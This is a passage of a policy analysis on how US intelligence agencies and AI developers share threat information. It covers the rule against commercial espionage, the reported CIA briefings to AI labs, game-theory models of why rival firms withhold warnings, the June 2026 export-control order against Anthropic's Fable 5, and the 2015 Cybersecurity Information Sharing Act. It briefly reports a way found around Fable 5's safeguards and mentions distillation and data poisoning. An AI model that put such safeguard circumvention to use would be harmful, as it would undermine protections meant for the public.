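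Cooperation on threats specific to AI is less developed. Only US agencies signed the September advisory on distillation, although the resellers and proxies involved operate in many countries. In April, the State Department had told its diplomats to raise distillation with their host governments. In June, NSPM-11 required the department to write a strategy for sharing US intelligence findings about foreign AI with allies "as appropriate". The administration has not said what it has shared.

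Hersman suggests starting with the existing relationship between CAISI and the AI Security Institute, and thinks a fully joint center would take too long to negotiate. Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with the US and Britain, could join later. Export controls are one obstacle, because they may bar a company from sending abroad a detailed description of how a model helps someone build a weapon. Many other governments also have little access to frontier models, so they would have less to contribute and more difficulty checking what they were told. France is outside these five countries, so Mistral would depend on French or EU authorities to pass a warning on.

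## May spy agencies pass secret intelligence to AI companies?

US intelligence agencies may tell an AI company that foreign spies are targeting it. It is less clear whether they may tell the company what a Chinese competitor is working on, because presidential orders forbid the agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage. In December 2026 The Washington Post reported that a CIA unit was briefing leading US developers on China's AI work.

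### Warning a company that it is a target

Suppose an agency intercepts a message in which a Chinese intelligence officer discusses recruiting an engineer at a US developer. If the agency passes this on, the developer can protect its engineer and its secrets, but it gains no other advantage. Agencies have long given companies such warnings, and the usual complaint is that they give too few. Shawn Henry, formerly the FBI's top cybersecurity official, told The Washington Times (2014) that agencies were holding back information that companies could use to defend their networks. Twelve years later, some executives still called the government's help one-sided, although military investigators said they were helping companies guard against foreign spies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*).

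The allegations concerned a woman close to the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. US officials suspected her of working for China's Ministry of State Security. In *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence*, Deeks and Eichensehr (2026) want Congress to find out whether other important companies are just as unaware that they are at risk.

AI developers may need such warnings more than most. Lohn (2026) told a US commission on China that many of them are "relative upstarts" with little experience of sophisticated espionage. In testimony on counterintelligence, Feith pointed out that much of the most sensitive US technology used to be in government laboratories and military facilities, but private companies now own a large share.

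A 2015 directive requires US intelligence agencies to warn anyone they learn is in danger of being killed, seriously injured or kidnapped. It doesn't cover the theft of a company's secrets, so an agency can decide that protecting its source matters more than protecting a developer's model weights.

### What the rule on commercial secrets says

President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 28 of 2014 banned spying to give "a competitive advantage to U.S. companies and U.S. business sectors commercially". President Biden's Executive Order 14086 of 2022 repeated the ban for "foreign private commercial information or trade secrets" (both quoted in Baker, 2025, *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?*). Both orders let agencies collect such information to protect the national security of the United States or its allies. Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, notes that agencies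 may also use it to catch foreign companies paying bribes or evading sanctions.

An agency may therefore steal a Chinese company's plans for the president's advisers to read, but not to help an American competitor win customers.

| What the agency learns | What it does | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese service is planning to break into a US developer | Warns the developer | Yes |
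| A Chinese developer can't get its new model to train properly on Chinese chips | Tells the White House | Yes |
| The same | Tells a US developer, so that it knows how far ahead it is | Disputed |
| A Chinese developer's training recipe | Gives it to a US developer to use in a product | No, if the purpose is commercial |

The disputed case is hard partly because the orders' wording leaves gaps. Both orders deal with signals intelligence, which means intercepted communications and other electronic data, so they don't literally cover a document that a recruited employee hands to a CIA officer. They also restrict the purpose for which an agency may collect a secret, but say little about what it may later do with a secret it collected for a permitted purpose. And a president who believes that AI will decide the next war could argue that helping a US developer isn't "commercial". During the Cold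 War, the US government gave private American defence contractors Soviet weapons plans that its spies had stolen.

The rule is a presidential policy, not a criminal law. The US statutes on economic espionage and trade secret theft exempt otherwise lawful activity by US government bodies (The Diplomat, 2015). A president could therefore withdraw the rule without asking Congress.

### Why presidents kept the rule

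The policy is much older than the two orders. Rascoff, in the University of Chicago Law Review, traces it back at least forty years. In the early 1970s, when Japanese carmakers began to threaten Detroit, the Nixon administration considered giving intelligence to American manufacturers, but the president's intelligence advisory board rejected the idea. Gerard Burke, who headed the board, recalled that its members thought the companies needed support but saw "obvious conflicts of interest" in the government providing it (Rascoff 2015).

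Stansfield Turner, President Carter's CIA director, raised the idea again, but his own officers resisted it. One later told another director, Robert Gates, that he was prepared to give his life for his country, "but not for a company".

Officials also worried that secret help for some companies would distort the domestic market. While the United States led in most technologies, it also had more secrets to lose than to gain if every country treated commercial spying as normal. In 2015, Obama persuaded China to condemn hacking for commercial advantage, and the G20 countries soon did the same. Baker considers that effort a failure because Chinese theft continued and neither China nor the G20 has renewed the pledge.

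### The reported CIA briefings

The Washington Post reported on 8 December 2026 that the briefings "appear to break with a long-standing policy" against giving American companies foreign trade secrets, according to Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026).

TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that one current and two former US officials confirmed the programme to the newspaper. One former official said that the CIA had created a new unit for the briefings. The current official and a former one said the briefings go to the main developers of language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company. The current official added that the administration had notified Congress.

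*China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026) says the briefings cover China's AI strategy, where its work is advancing or struggling, and which American technologies its intelligence services want.

The Post could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is. The companies declined to comment or didn't respond. The CIA also declined to comment, including on how the briefings fit with Biden's order. The NSA, by contrast, speaks openly about helping developers defend themselves. The Post disclosed that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.

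Statements from three officials are reasonable evidence that the briefings exist, but the officials described the contents only vaguely. TechSpot's claim that the CIA "has crossed a line" therefore goes further than the evidence. A briefing on where China is struggling could be general analysis that any think tank might publish, or it could include a Chinese company's unpublished test results. Neither account reports that the CIA gave anyone stolen code, chip designs or training recipes. Doing so would be much harder to reconcile with the rule.

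### China's reply

Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said on 9 December that China was "gravely concerned". She accused US agencies of treating competition as a security issue and of stealing trade secrets from other countries, and said China would protect its companies' interests. Stan doesn't mention any evidence from the ministry about the briefings.

China had made a similar complaint in September, after CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said that the United States was spying on China more broadly. He spoke on the 8th, the same day that three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. The state-run Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026) reported that Ellis thought information held by Chinese AI, chip and biotechnology companies could count as intelligence. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic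 espionage remarks* (2026) noted that his remarks raised tensions before a planned meeting of the two countries' leaders.

China's commerce ministry replied with a statement, *中方正告美方：立即停止对华间谍活动* (2026), which cites both US orders and accuses the United States of ignoring limits it had set for itself. According to the published accounts, Ellis was describing collection, which the orders allow for national security, so his remarks don't support the accusation. The December report offers stronger support because it says American companies receive some of the results.

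### The case for relaxing the rule

David Cohen, deputy director of the CIA under Obama and Biden, wants the government to formally lift the ban. In his Foreign Affairs essay *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), he accepts that the ban made sense when technology that mattered for national security came mostly from government programmes and the United States was usually ahead. Now private companies produce the important advances in AI, semiconductors and quantum science, and China has caught up in many fields. Cohen argues that the United States has put itself at a disadvantage by refusing to spy for its companies.

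Cohen cites a count of 224 Chinese-sponsored espionage incidents against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half aimed at commercial technology. The count supports the claim that China spies to get commercial technology, but it doesn't show that American companies would gain much from spying in return.

Others agree with at least part of the proposal. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, recommends that the government share intelligence on foreign commercial actors with US companies. Baker argues that no other country has given up commercial spying and that Britain lists its economic well-being as a legitimate aim of intelligence work. Baker also thinks the United States could drop the rule without breaking the agreement that lets companies move personal data there from the EU. European law required the United States to state the purposes of its surveillance, but not to ban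 commercial spying.

The argument is weaker for AI than for some other industries. Cohen says restraint made sense while the United States was ahead, and it is still some months ahead in AI. Leading Chinese developers also publish technical reports and many of their models' weights, so an American laboratory can legally learn a good deal from them. An American company would probably gain less from a stolen Chinese recipe than a Chinese company would from an American one.

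Intelligence about a rival's progress might be more useful to a developer than intelligence about the rival's technical methods. A developer that wrongly believes a Chinese company is about to overtake it may cut short its safety tests, and accurate information could prevent that. But if the rival really is close, accurate information could make the developer hurry.

### Who would get the secrets?

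Baker remembers that in the early 1990s, government lawyers asked which company they would give a valuable commercial secret to. A company may have foreign shareholders or weak security, or be too small to use the information. An official who chooses one company has to justify the choice to the others and to the members of Congress who represent them.

The problem is acute in AI because so few companies are involved. If five large developers learn which research directions have failed in China, they can avoid spending money on them, while a start-up that isn't told may pursue them. The administration could also reward companies with access to intelligence. It has already told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies.

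Peter Chase, a former US diplomat, called corruption the most obvious danger and said choosing the recipients could become a mess, as the Chinese outlet 观察者网 reported in *CIA前高官直说了：咱们要明着偷中国技术* (2026). Baker suspects such corruption occurred in China, where generals who oversaw hacking may have sold stolen secrets to the highest bidder. He admits he may be wrong.

Cohen would share intelligence only in designated frontier technologies, collect it only from adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and set up oversight to stop officials from using it for political or personal ends. Baker would start with industries that China has already targeted, and would help only companies that improve their security and limit foreign investors. These conditions would reduce favouritism between industries, but within AI they would favour large companies, which can afford to meet them.

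### Losing an argument, and inviting retaliation

At the June 2026 House hearing on Chinese espionage, Representative Ro Khanna said, "We don't steal China's technology; they shouldn't be stealing ours" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A US official would find it hard to say this to a foreign government if the CIA were giving Chinese secrets to OpenAI.

Baker thinks the distinction was never worth much, because the United States already steals commercial secrets for its own officials to read. He is right that it didn't stop China. But US diplomats have been asking other governments to act against Chinese distillation, and those governments may be less willing to help if they think the United States and China do the same thing. Chase raised a similar objection when he asked who would apply for patents in a country known for taking companies' technology and giving it to their competitors.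 Cohen would limit the practice to adversary states, which partly answers Chase, but a German or Korean company would have to trust that the limit would last.

China's commerce ministry threatened a response in September, saying it had "the firm will and ample means" to punish illegal acts under laws such as its Counter-Espionage Law, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). US companies' employees in China would be the easiest people to investigate. In October, China's science ministry proposed new export restrictions on 14 technologies, including some in AI, and the commerce ministry published draft rules to protect trade secrets from foreigners. Neither can be retaliation for the CIA briefings, because both came before the briefings were reported.

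Chinese intelligence services already target US developers. Secret briefings would give them another reason to break in, because a developer's offices would then contain clues to what the CIA knows and who its sources are.

More recipients also means more chances of a leak. Suppose each of five companies sends ten people to the briefings, and each person has a 1 percent chance per year of revealing something, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is

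1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39, or 39 percent

The 1 percent figure is only an assumption, but the recorder allegedly hidden at OpenAI suggests that developers can have trouble keeping their own conversations private.

### Can agencies keep the two kinds of intelligence apart?

A warning often contains information about a competitor. If an agency tells a developer that a Chinese company is trying to steal its design for connecting 100,000 chips, the developer also learns that the Chinese company probably doesn't have a good design of its own. If the agency warns that a rival is using false accounts to collect answers about biology, the developer can guess that the rival's next model will be good at biology.

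Intelligence that looks commercial can also be useful for security. A Chinese company that has failed to train a model on domestic chips has more reason to copy an American one, so news of the failure could help the American developer's security team decide when to watch for suspicious accounts.

An agency therefore can't sort its reports by subject alone. It could ask whether the recipient needs each fact to protect something. To defend the chip design, for example, a developer needs to know that someone wants to steal it and how they plan to do so, but not how badly the Chinese company's current system performs. An agency could also ask whether it would give the same information to every company facing the threat. If it wouldn't, it may be favouring some of them.

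Limiting how companies use the intelligence would also help. The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to use each other's warnings only for safety and security, and the government could set the same condition. That condition would be hard to enforce, because a security chief who learns that a rival's training run has failed can't forget it when discussing product release dates.

The briefings the Post describes seem to mix security warnings with commercially useful intelligence. Telling developers which technologies Chinese intelligence services want is an ordinary warning. Knowing where China is advancing or struggling helps somewhat with defense, but it is at least as useful for planning products. The current official conceded that it is debatable whether even the government's routine cyber threat briefings give companies an edge.

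### From a secret report to a company's defences

Before a company can receive secret intelligence, someone there normally needs a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation that often takes months. A company that wants to keep classified documents also needs a clearance for its premises, and officials check whether foreigners own or influence the company. Staff read or discuss the most sensitive material in a room built to prevent eavesdropping, and leave their phones outside.

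A developer without a secure room for viewing secret intelligence can send people to a government building to see it. In urgent cases, an agency can also grant someone access for a single day, as US agencies did for state election officials in 2018.

Even when a company's security chief has a clearance, the agency usually has to produce a version of the intelligence without the secret parts before the company can use it. If the network address of an attacker's server is classified, the security chief can't enter it into the company's ordinary security software. They also can't explain to an uncleared engineer why a login urgently needs to be replaced.

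Intelligence agencies often write this version below a "tearline", a mark that separates the full report from a summary that more people may see. The agency that obtained the information normally has to approve the wording, and any other agencies that contributed may have to as well. The invented example below shows how much detail a report can lose.

| Version | What it contains | Who may read it |
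|---|---|---|
| Top-secret report, 2 November | An employee of a Chinese contractor says that colleagues have a stolen login for a named developer's cloud account and will use it on 14 November to copy model weights | A small number of officials |
| Briefing for cleared staff | A Chinese contractor has a login for the developer's cloud account and plans to use it in mid-November | The developer's security chief and a few colleagues |
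| Unclassified warning | A foreign group may use stolen logins to reach AI developers' cloud accounts | Anyone at the company |
| Public advisory | AI developers should protect their cloud accounts against stolen logins | Everyone, including the attackers |

The developer could use the full report to replace one login and watch one account on a particular Saturday, but if it had only the unclassified warning, it might have to replace thousands of logins without knowing how urgent this is. If it takes two weeks to remove details that identify the source and get approval, the warning arrives on 16 November, two days after the theft.

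The agency has a good reason to remove the details. Suppose only four people at the contractor knew about the planned theft. If the developer replaces the stolen login the day before, the contractor will suspect those four. So even a successful defence can expose the source. The agency could ask the cloud provider to make all its customers replace their logins that week, which would look like routine maintenance, but then it would have to share the secret with the provider.

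Without the source, a company also can't tell whether a warning is new evidence or just its own earlier report to CISA coming back.

Baker's main practical lesson is that companies have to tell agencies what information they need. He recalls that before the first war against Iraq, agencies produced excellent reports on the country's leaders and army, but nobody could tell a tank commander how deep the sand was. An agency may spend months learning which Chinese ministry ordered an attack on a developer, when the security team most needs to know which login the attackers stole. The team can only ask for that if some of its members have clearances and talk to the agency regularly. Even then, Baker warns, a commercial secret may be public by the time a spy has stolen it and someone has written it up.

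## Why do competing firms hold information back?

An AI developer that warns its rivals about an attack bears the burden of doing so, while the rivals get most of the benefit. Firms may still share information if they expect to deal with each other for a long time and can tell who is withholding it. AI developers also have their own reasons for caution. In June 2026, for example, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models a day after Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about a flaw in one of them.

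### A game between two rivals

Suppose that every month, developers A and B each notice an attack that the other has missed. Each has to decide whether to send a warning without knowing what the other will do. A warning is worth 10 to the company that receives it. The sender loses 5, because staff have to write the warning up, it may expose how the sender detects attacks, and it strengthens a competitor.

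| | B shares | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | Each gains 5 | A loses 5, B gains 10 |
| A stays silent | A gains 10, B loses 5 | Each gets 0 |

Suppose two competing firms, A and B, each decide whether to share information about attackers. If B shares, A gets 10 by staying silent and 5 by sharing. If B stays silent, A gets 0 by staying silent and loses 5 by sharing. A is therefore better off by 5 if it stays silent, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both stay silent and get nothing, although each would have gained 5 if both had shared. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to share doesn't solve it, because each firm still gains by breaking the promise.

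If the two companies face the same choice every month, B can punish A's silence by staying silent too. Let d be the value A puts on a gain next month compared with the same gain now. Suppose B would respond to a single silence by never sharing again. A then compares two totals:

sharing every month: 5 + 5d + 5d² + … = 5 ÷ (1 − d)

taking one warning without giving one: 10

Sharing and taking the 10 are worth the same to A when d is 0.5. If d is 0.8, sharing is worth 25, so A does better to continue. If d is 0.3, sharing is worth only about 7, so A does better to take the 10. In general, for sharing to continue, d has to be at least what a firm loses by giving a warning divided by what a firm gains by receiving one.

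A threshold of one half can be hard to meet, because d includes the chance that the arrangement will still exist next month. Few companies care only half as much about next month's money as about this month's, but a company that expects to merge, or to pull so far ahead that its rivals have nothing useful to tell it, may put that chance quite low. A known end date is worse, because it removes the reason to share in any month. If both companies know that December is the last month, neither shares in December, so neither has anything to lose by staying silent in November, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

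Even patient companies may not share. If A expects B to stay silent forever, A has no reason to begin.

### Unequal firms, hidden silence and newcomers

A developer with more customers usually sees more attacks. Suppose the small company's warnings are worth only 6 to the large one, while the large company's are still worth 10 to the small one. The large company now gains 1 a month from the exchange and will keep sharing only if d is at least 0.83. If the small company's warnings are worth only 4, the large company loses 1 a month and won't keep sharing, however patient it is. The small company could pay it 3 a month to stay, which would leave each company 2 a month ahead.

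*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) proves a similar result for companies that share data rather than warnings. Under certain assumptions, competitors can always find an arrangement that benefits all of them, with some sharing more than others. In tests on real data, however, the gains were substantial mainly when the companies started with similar amounts of it.

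The game also assumes that B can see whether A shared. In practice, A can say that it had a quiet month. If B discovers a hidden silence with probability q, A may collect several free warnings before B stops sending them, and the condition for honest sharing becomes

d ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + q)

The threshold is 0.5 when B always finds out, 0.8 when B finds out a quarter of the time, and 0.91 when B finds out a tenth of the time.

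Sometimes A really has had a quiet month. If each company wrongly suspects the other in 5 percent of months, and the first suspicion ends the exchange for good, two honest companies have only a 29 percent chance of still sharing after a year. So the punishment has to be milder than in the simple game.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, studied this problem using the same kind of payoffs, but added an outside monitor that publishes a sometimes inaccurate rating of each company's honesty. They proved that companies can sustain almost full disclosure if they are patient enough. In their two-company example, a company with a bad rating gives up some of its future gains to the other, so the exchange continues. Companies can also keep sharing without a monitor if they have somewhere to report their suspicions of each other.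 The proofs don't establish how patient real companies are.

A newcomer has no record to judge, and may join, collect some warnings and leave. With the original numbers, A could ask the newcomer to share for two months before receiving anything. The newcomer would lose 10 during that time, as much as it could gain by later taking one warning without sharing in return. An honest newcomer would recover the 10 in two months of normal exchange. But a start-up that sees few attacks would have little to share during the trial period.

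If a group can exclude members that stay silent, it can discipline them more easily when it is larger. Suppose six companies share warnings, and each warning is useful to the other five. A member that stays silent saves 5 a month, but if the others exclude it, it loses warnings worth 50. This example overstates the benefit of adding members, because their warnings will often overlap. Each new member is also another competitor reading the warnings, so sending one may hurt the sender more.

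### Free riding without any rivalry

Two older economic models lead to different conclusions about how competitors behave. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found that companies can fail to share information even if sending a warning costs nothing and they aren't trying to hurt each other.

In Gordon and colleagues' model, two companies each decide how much to spend on security and what share of the resulting knowledge to pass on. Shared knowledge makes a breach of the other company less likely. The researchers assumed that a breach costs a company the same amount whether or not the other company also suffers one. This excludes an obvious reason to keep quiet, which is that a company might profit from a rival's breach.

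Both companies would gain if an outside body could enforce sharing. In the simplest model, a dollar's worth of a partner's knowledge replaces a dollar of a company's own spending. If two companies would each spend $10 million alone, but must share half of what they learn, each would spend about $6.7 million and be just as safe as before.

In other versions, sharing can make a company either safer or less safe. In one example, the company cuts its security spending so much that its chance of a breach rises from 0.185 to 0.194 percent. It still saves money overall, because the spending cut is larger than the increase in its expected losses from breaches.

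When companies A and B can each choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. The more A shares, the less B needs to spend on its own security, and the less B then learns that could help A. A therefore does better by sharing nothing, so that B has to do its own security work.

This effect is probably weaker among frontier developers than among ordinary companies. The most capable states can still defeat frontier developers' defences, so a developer that saves money because of a good warning has plenty of other security problems to spend it on. But a developer might well leave an expensive task, such as tracking the resellers of fake accounts, to a rival that already does it.

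Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member of a sharing group for the other members' actual losses from breaches. In return, each would get a fixed subsidy equal to the losses the group would expect if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. Every company would then have the same interest in preventing a rival's breach as its own. However, the group would have to know how large the losses were, and OpenAI and Google seem unlikely to agree on how much a stolen training recipe was worth.

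### When competition makes sharing more valuable

In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) modeled two companies that sell competing products and found that rivalry can encourage sharing. The companies first choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices.

Customers may trust two competing companies more if they know that the two cooperate on security, which raises demand for both products. But shared information can leak, and a company whose breach becomes public loses customers, some of them to its rival. Sharing also saves the rival money on its own security.

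When A shares information, demand for B's product rises and B can charge more. A then faces less pressure to keep its own price low, so it can charge more too. Companies whose products are closer substitutes gain more from avoiding a price war, so they share more. Larger companies also share more, because they earn the extra margin on more sales.

This result holds only if sharing makes customers more willing to buy and one company's security spending doesn't draw too many customers away from the other. If sharing doesn't make customers more willing to buy, the companies share nothing. The result can also reverse if shared knowledge reduces the rival's cost of serving each additional customer, because the rival would then cut its prices. Even under favourable conditions, the companies never share everything, and they share less than would be best for society.

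Leading AI models are close substitutes for many tasks, and their developers are large, so some of the conditions seem to hold. The condition about customer trust is more doubtful. A bank might buy more AI services if it knew that developers warned each other about poisoned data, but if it learned that one developer's data had been poisoned, it might switch to another developer. Customers also have mixed interests in sharing, because companies gain from it partly through higher prices.

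Nobody appears to have tested either model against records of what competing companies told each other, and such a test would be difficult because those records are confidential. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48 percent of respondents to one question said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 percent said it notified an ISAC. Either free riding or embarrassment could explain those answers.

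Most later work also consists of models. *Cooperation and Free Riding in Cyber Security Information-Sharing Programs* describes a simulation of how managers and security staff decide what to contribute. *Supply Chain Information Sharing among Competitors* (2026) finds that rivals may share information about demand when doing so lets each firm concentrate on its strongest markets. That model deals with sales forecasts and leaves out privacy concerns, so it is of little use for understanding how a company decides whether to admit to a break-in.

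### Admitting a breach at a bad moment

Share prices tend to fall when a company announces a breach, according to two studies that Naghizadeh and Liu cite. The timing of the announcement matters especially for a company about to sell shares. Anthropic filed confidentially for a public share sale in May 2026, according to No Smoke Sport's *Anthropic disables Claude Fable 5 models over US export control order* (2026).

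Suppose a developer plans to sell $20 billion of shares, and news of a breach would lower the price by 2 percent. The developer would lose $400 million, far more than it could expect to gain from a rival's warnings that month. Sharing a confidential warning with a 1 percent chance of leaking would have an expected cost of only $4 million, but the developer would still be tempted to wait until after the sale. By then, the attacker may have replaced most of the network addresses in the warning.

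Fear of losing contracts can also lead firms to hold information back. After criminals breached Mercor in 2026, Meta paused its work with the company. A supplier with a few very large customers could lose much of its income this way, so it has good reason to find out what happened before telling anyone. Rivals might also use the news to win customers. The Frontier Model Forum's members are not allowed to use each other's warnings this way, but a salesperson could mention a breach without saying how they learned of it.

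Distillation is less embarrassing for a developer to report than a break-in, because the developer can say that an unscrupulous competitor copied its good product. Three developers complained publicly about distillation in February 2026, whereas OpenAI had kept quiet about a 2023 break-in. Public reports therefore probably overstate how common distillation is relative to break-ins.

### What a warning gives away

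A useful warning often reveals something about the sender. If a developer reports that an intruder used its unreleased model to find unknown flaws in a popular web browser, its rivals learn that the model exists and roughly how good it is at hacking. They might respond by releasing their own model sooner. If the developer left out the model's abilities, the recipients wouldn't know how urgently to check their browsers.

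Sharing can also ruin a detection method. Suppose a developer recognises a distiller's accounts by a rare spelling mistake in the prompts. If it keeps this to itself, it can close 100 accounts a month for a year, or 1,200 in total. If it tells five rivals and all six companies immediately close 100 accounts each, the distiller will probably look for the cause and correct the mistake. The six companies would then have closed only 600 accounts.

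So a company that withholds information isn't always being selfish, although in this example withholding it protects only that company. The recipients could keep the method working for longer by watching the matching accounts for a while and closing them at irregular intervals, but the sender would have to trust all five to do this.

### The order against Anthropic's models

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around the model's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

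The next afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by the programmer Willison (2026).

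The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

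Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government had reacted far more strongly than the findings justified, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The think tank R Street objected that the government hadn't imposed similar controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the same technique worked on it.

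The order gives companies a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that the government punishes companies for reporting their own problems, because the information came from Amazon. A developer could even conclude that it should report a flaw first, so that officials hear its account before a competitor's. The order more clearly threatens sharing between companies. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers this kind of flaw. A member may now wonder whether, if it describes a problem to five rivals, one of them will mention it in a call with the White House.

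Even a small chance that a report will lead to a model's withdrawal can outweigh the benefits of sharing. Suppose that, in the units of the game, a company gains 5 by reporting a flaw and loses 2,000 if its best model is withdrawn for nearly three weeks. It should then stay silent if it thinks the report has more than a 1 in 400 chance of causing the withdrawal.

Other developers may consider themselves safer than Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. GDN Online, citing The Information, reported that a US official said the administration was unlikely to impose similar restrictions on other AI companies. That might reassure OpenAI, but it would also suggest that a company's risk in reporting a flaw depends on how well it gets on with the administration. Hersman wrote in July that the "seemingly punitive and arbitrary" use of the controls had left little trust between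 the government and AI companies.

### Can the government keep a report safe?

A company that trusts the government's intentions may still doubt that it can keep information secure. In November 2026, hackers got into a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse public and commercial information. A source quoted in Starks's *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (2026) said the hackers hadn't reached any classified networks. It was unclear who was responsible or what information they had obtained, according to the Associated Press's *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says* (2026).

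Unclassified information can still help an attacker. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress pointed out that an intruder who sees what analysts are searching for can learn about US priorities and blind spots. Similarly, a developer's report of a break-in could show another attacker which systems hold the model weights and how the first intruder got close to them.

Besides the CIA system, hackers had reached an Agriculture Department system for paying farmers, and the FBI was investigating a breach of its national criminal information database, according to Xinhua's *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026). None of these accounts mentions reports from AI companies. Developers are breached too, so keeping a report in-house doesn't necessarily keep it safe. But every copy gives attackers another place to look, and a company can limit the damage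 by sharing the attacker's traces without describing its own network.

Organisations that handle reports for others can leak too. Gal-Or and Ghose describe two incidents in 2003 involving CERT, a US government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws. In one, a security company cut ties with CERT after accusing it of passing the company's findings to potential competitors. In the other, a hacker intercepted a report about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

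### Making it cheaper to share

Companies can lower the cost of a warning by removing the sender's name. If that reduces the cost in the original game from 5 to 2, the two rivals need a d of only 0.2 to keep sharing. Removing the name doesn't change the result of a single round, because staying silent still saves a company 2.

Anonymity is hard to keep in an industry with so few companies. Sacks referred to Amazon only as a trusted partner of Anthropic and the government, but Axios named the company the day after the order. A warning about prompts aimed at a particular model's hidden reasoning would reveal its sender just as quickly. Anonymity also makes free riding easier, because members can't see who never contributes.

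A trusted intermediary can deal with both problems. It knows who sent each warning, so it can remove identifying details, combine similar reports and notice which members have stopped reporting. It could then publish the kind of rating that Naghizadeh and Liu propose without revealing who reported what. The Frontier Model Forum might do this for its six members, but they fund it, so it might hesitate to give one of them a bad rating.

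Hersman proposes a fusion center that would combine companies' anonymised data before sharing the results. Her proposed ban on using the data to punish companies might not have prevented the June order, because the government said it was acting to protect the public. Officials could not reasonably promise to ignore a real emergency, but they could promise to show the developer the evidence and give it a fixed time to respond, unless the danger is immediate.

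Meserole asked Congress in June for clear guidance on how agencies treat information that companies volunteer, including when the agencies might have to make it public. Companies also worry about antitrust law and liability, and a trusted intermediary can't remove those concerns by itself.

In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, two companies both share more and earn higher profits when one commits to how much it will share before the other decides, rather than both deciding at the same time. A large developer could try this by promising to warn other developers within a day of confirming an attack. The others would need some way to check that it kept the promise.

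## Which laws protect the sharing, and which stand in its way?

US law strongly protects a company that shares the network address an intruder used. The protection is doubtful for sharing a list of accounts used in distillation, and weak for sharing the name of a suspected employee. Most of this protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which Congress has repeatedly let expire. As of 8 December 2026, the Act was due to expire in three days.

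### What companies may share under the 2015 Act

Congress passed the Act after several foreign attacks on US companies, including the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures (CNAS, 2026). *Title 6* of the U.S. Code lets a company give a "cyber threat indicator" to any other company or to the federal government "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so a state privacy law that would normally forbid the disclosure doesn't apply.

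An indicator is information that someone needs in order to describe or identify one of the things in this table. The examples are invented.

| What the information describes | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Malicious reconnaissance | Traffic that tests whether a server lacks a recent security update |
| A way to defeat a security control | A method of getting past the login for the servers that hold model weights |
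| A security vulnerability | A bug in the software that runs the model |
| A way to trick a legitimate user into helping | A fake job offer with an infected attachment |
| Malicious command and control | The server from which an intruder directs a hidden program |
| Actual or potential harm | The kinds of files the intruder copied |
| Any other attribute of a threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it | The hours at which the intruder works |

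Companies may also share "defensive measures", such as a firewall rule that blocks an attack. These can't include counter-attacks, so a developer may not break into a thief's server to delete stolen weights.

The Act protects a company only if it shares for a cybersecurity purpose. DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives the example of a supplier that hackers have compromised. A researcher may name the supplier to the supplier's customers so that they can check their systems, but a competitor may not do so to sell its own product. The guidance doesn't bind courts, which could read the Act differently.

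### Removing personal information

Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any information that it knows is personal and that isn't directly related to the threat. It can do this manually or with software.

A company that receives a malicious email, for example, may share the sender's address, the subject line and the attachment. It would normally remove the names of the employees who received the email. But if hackers have taken over one person's account and are using it to attack other companies, the company may share the account's exact address because those companies may need it.

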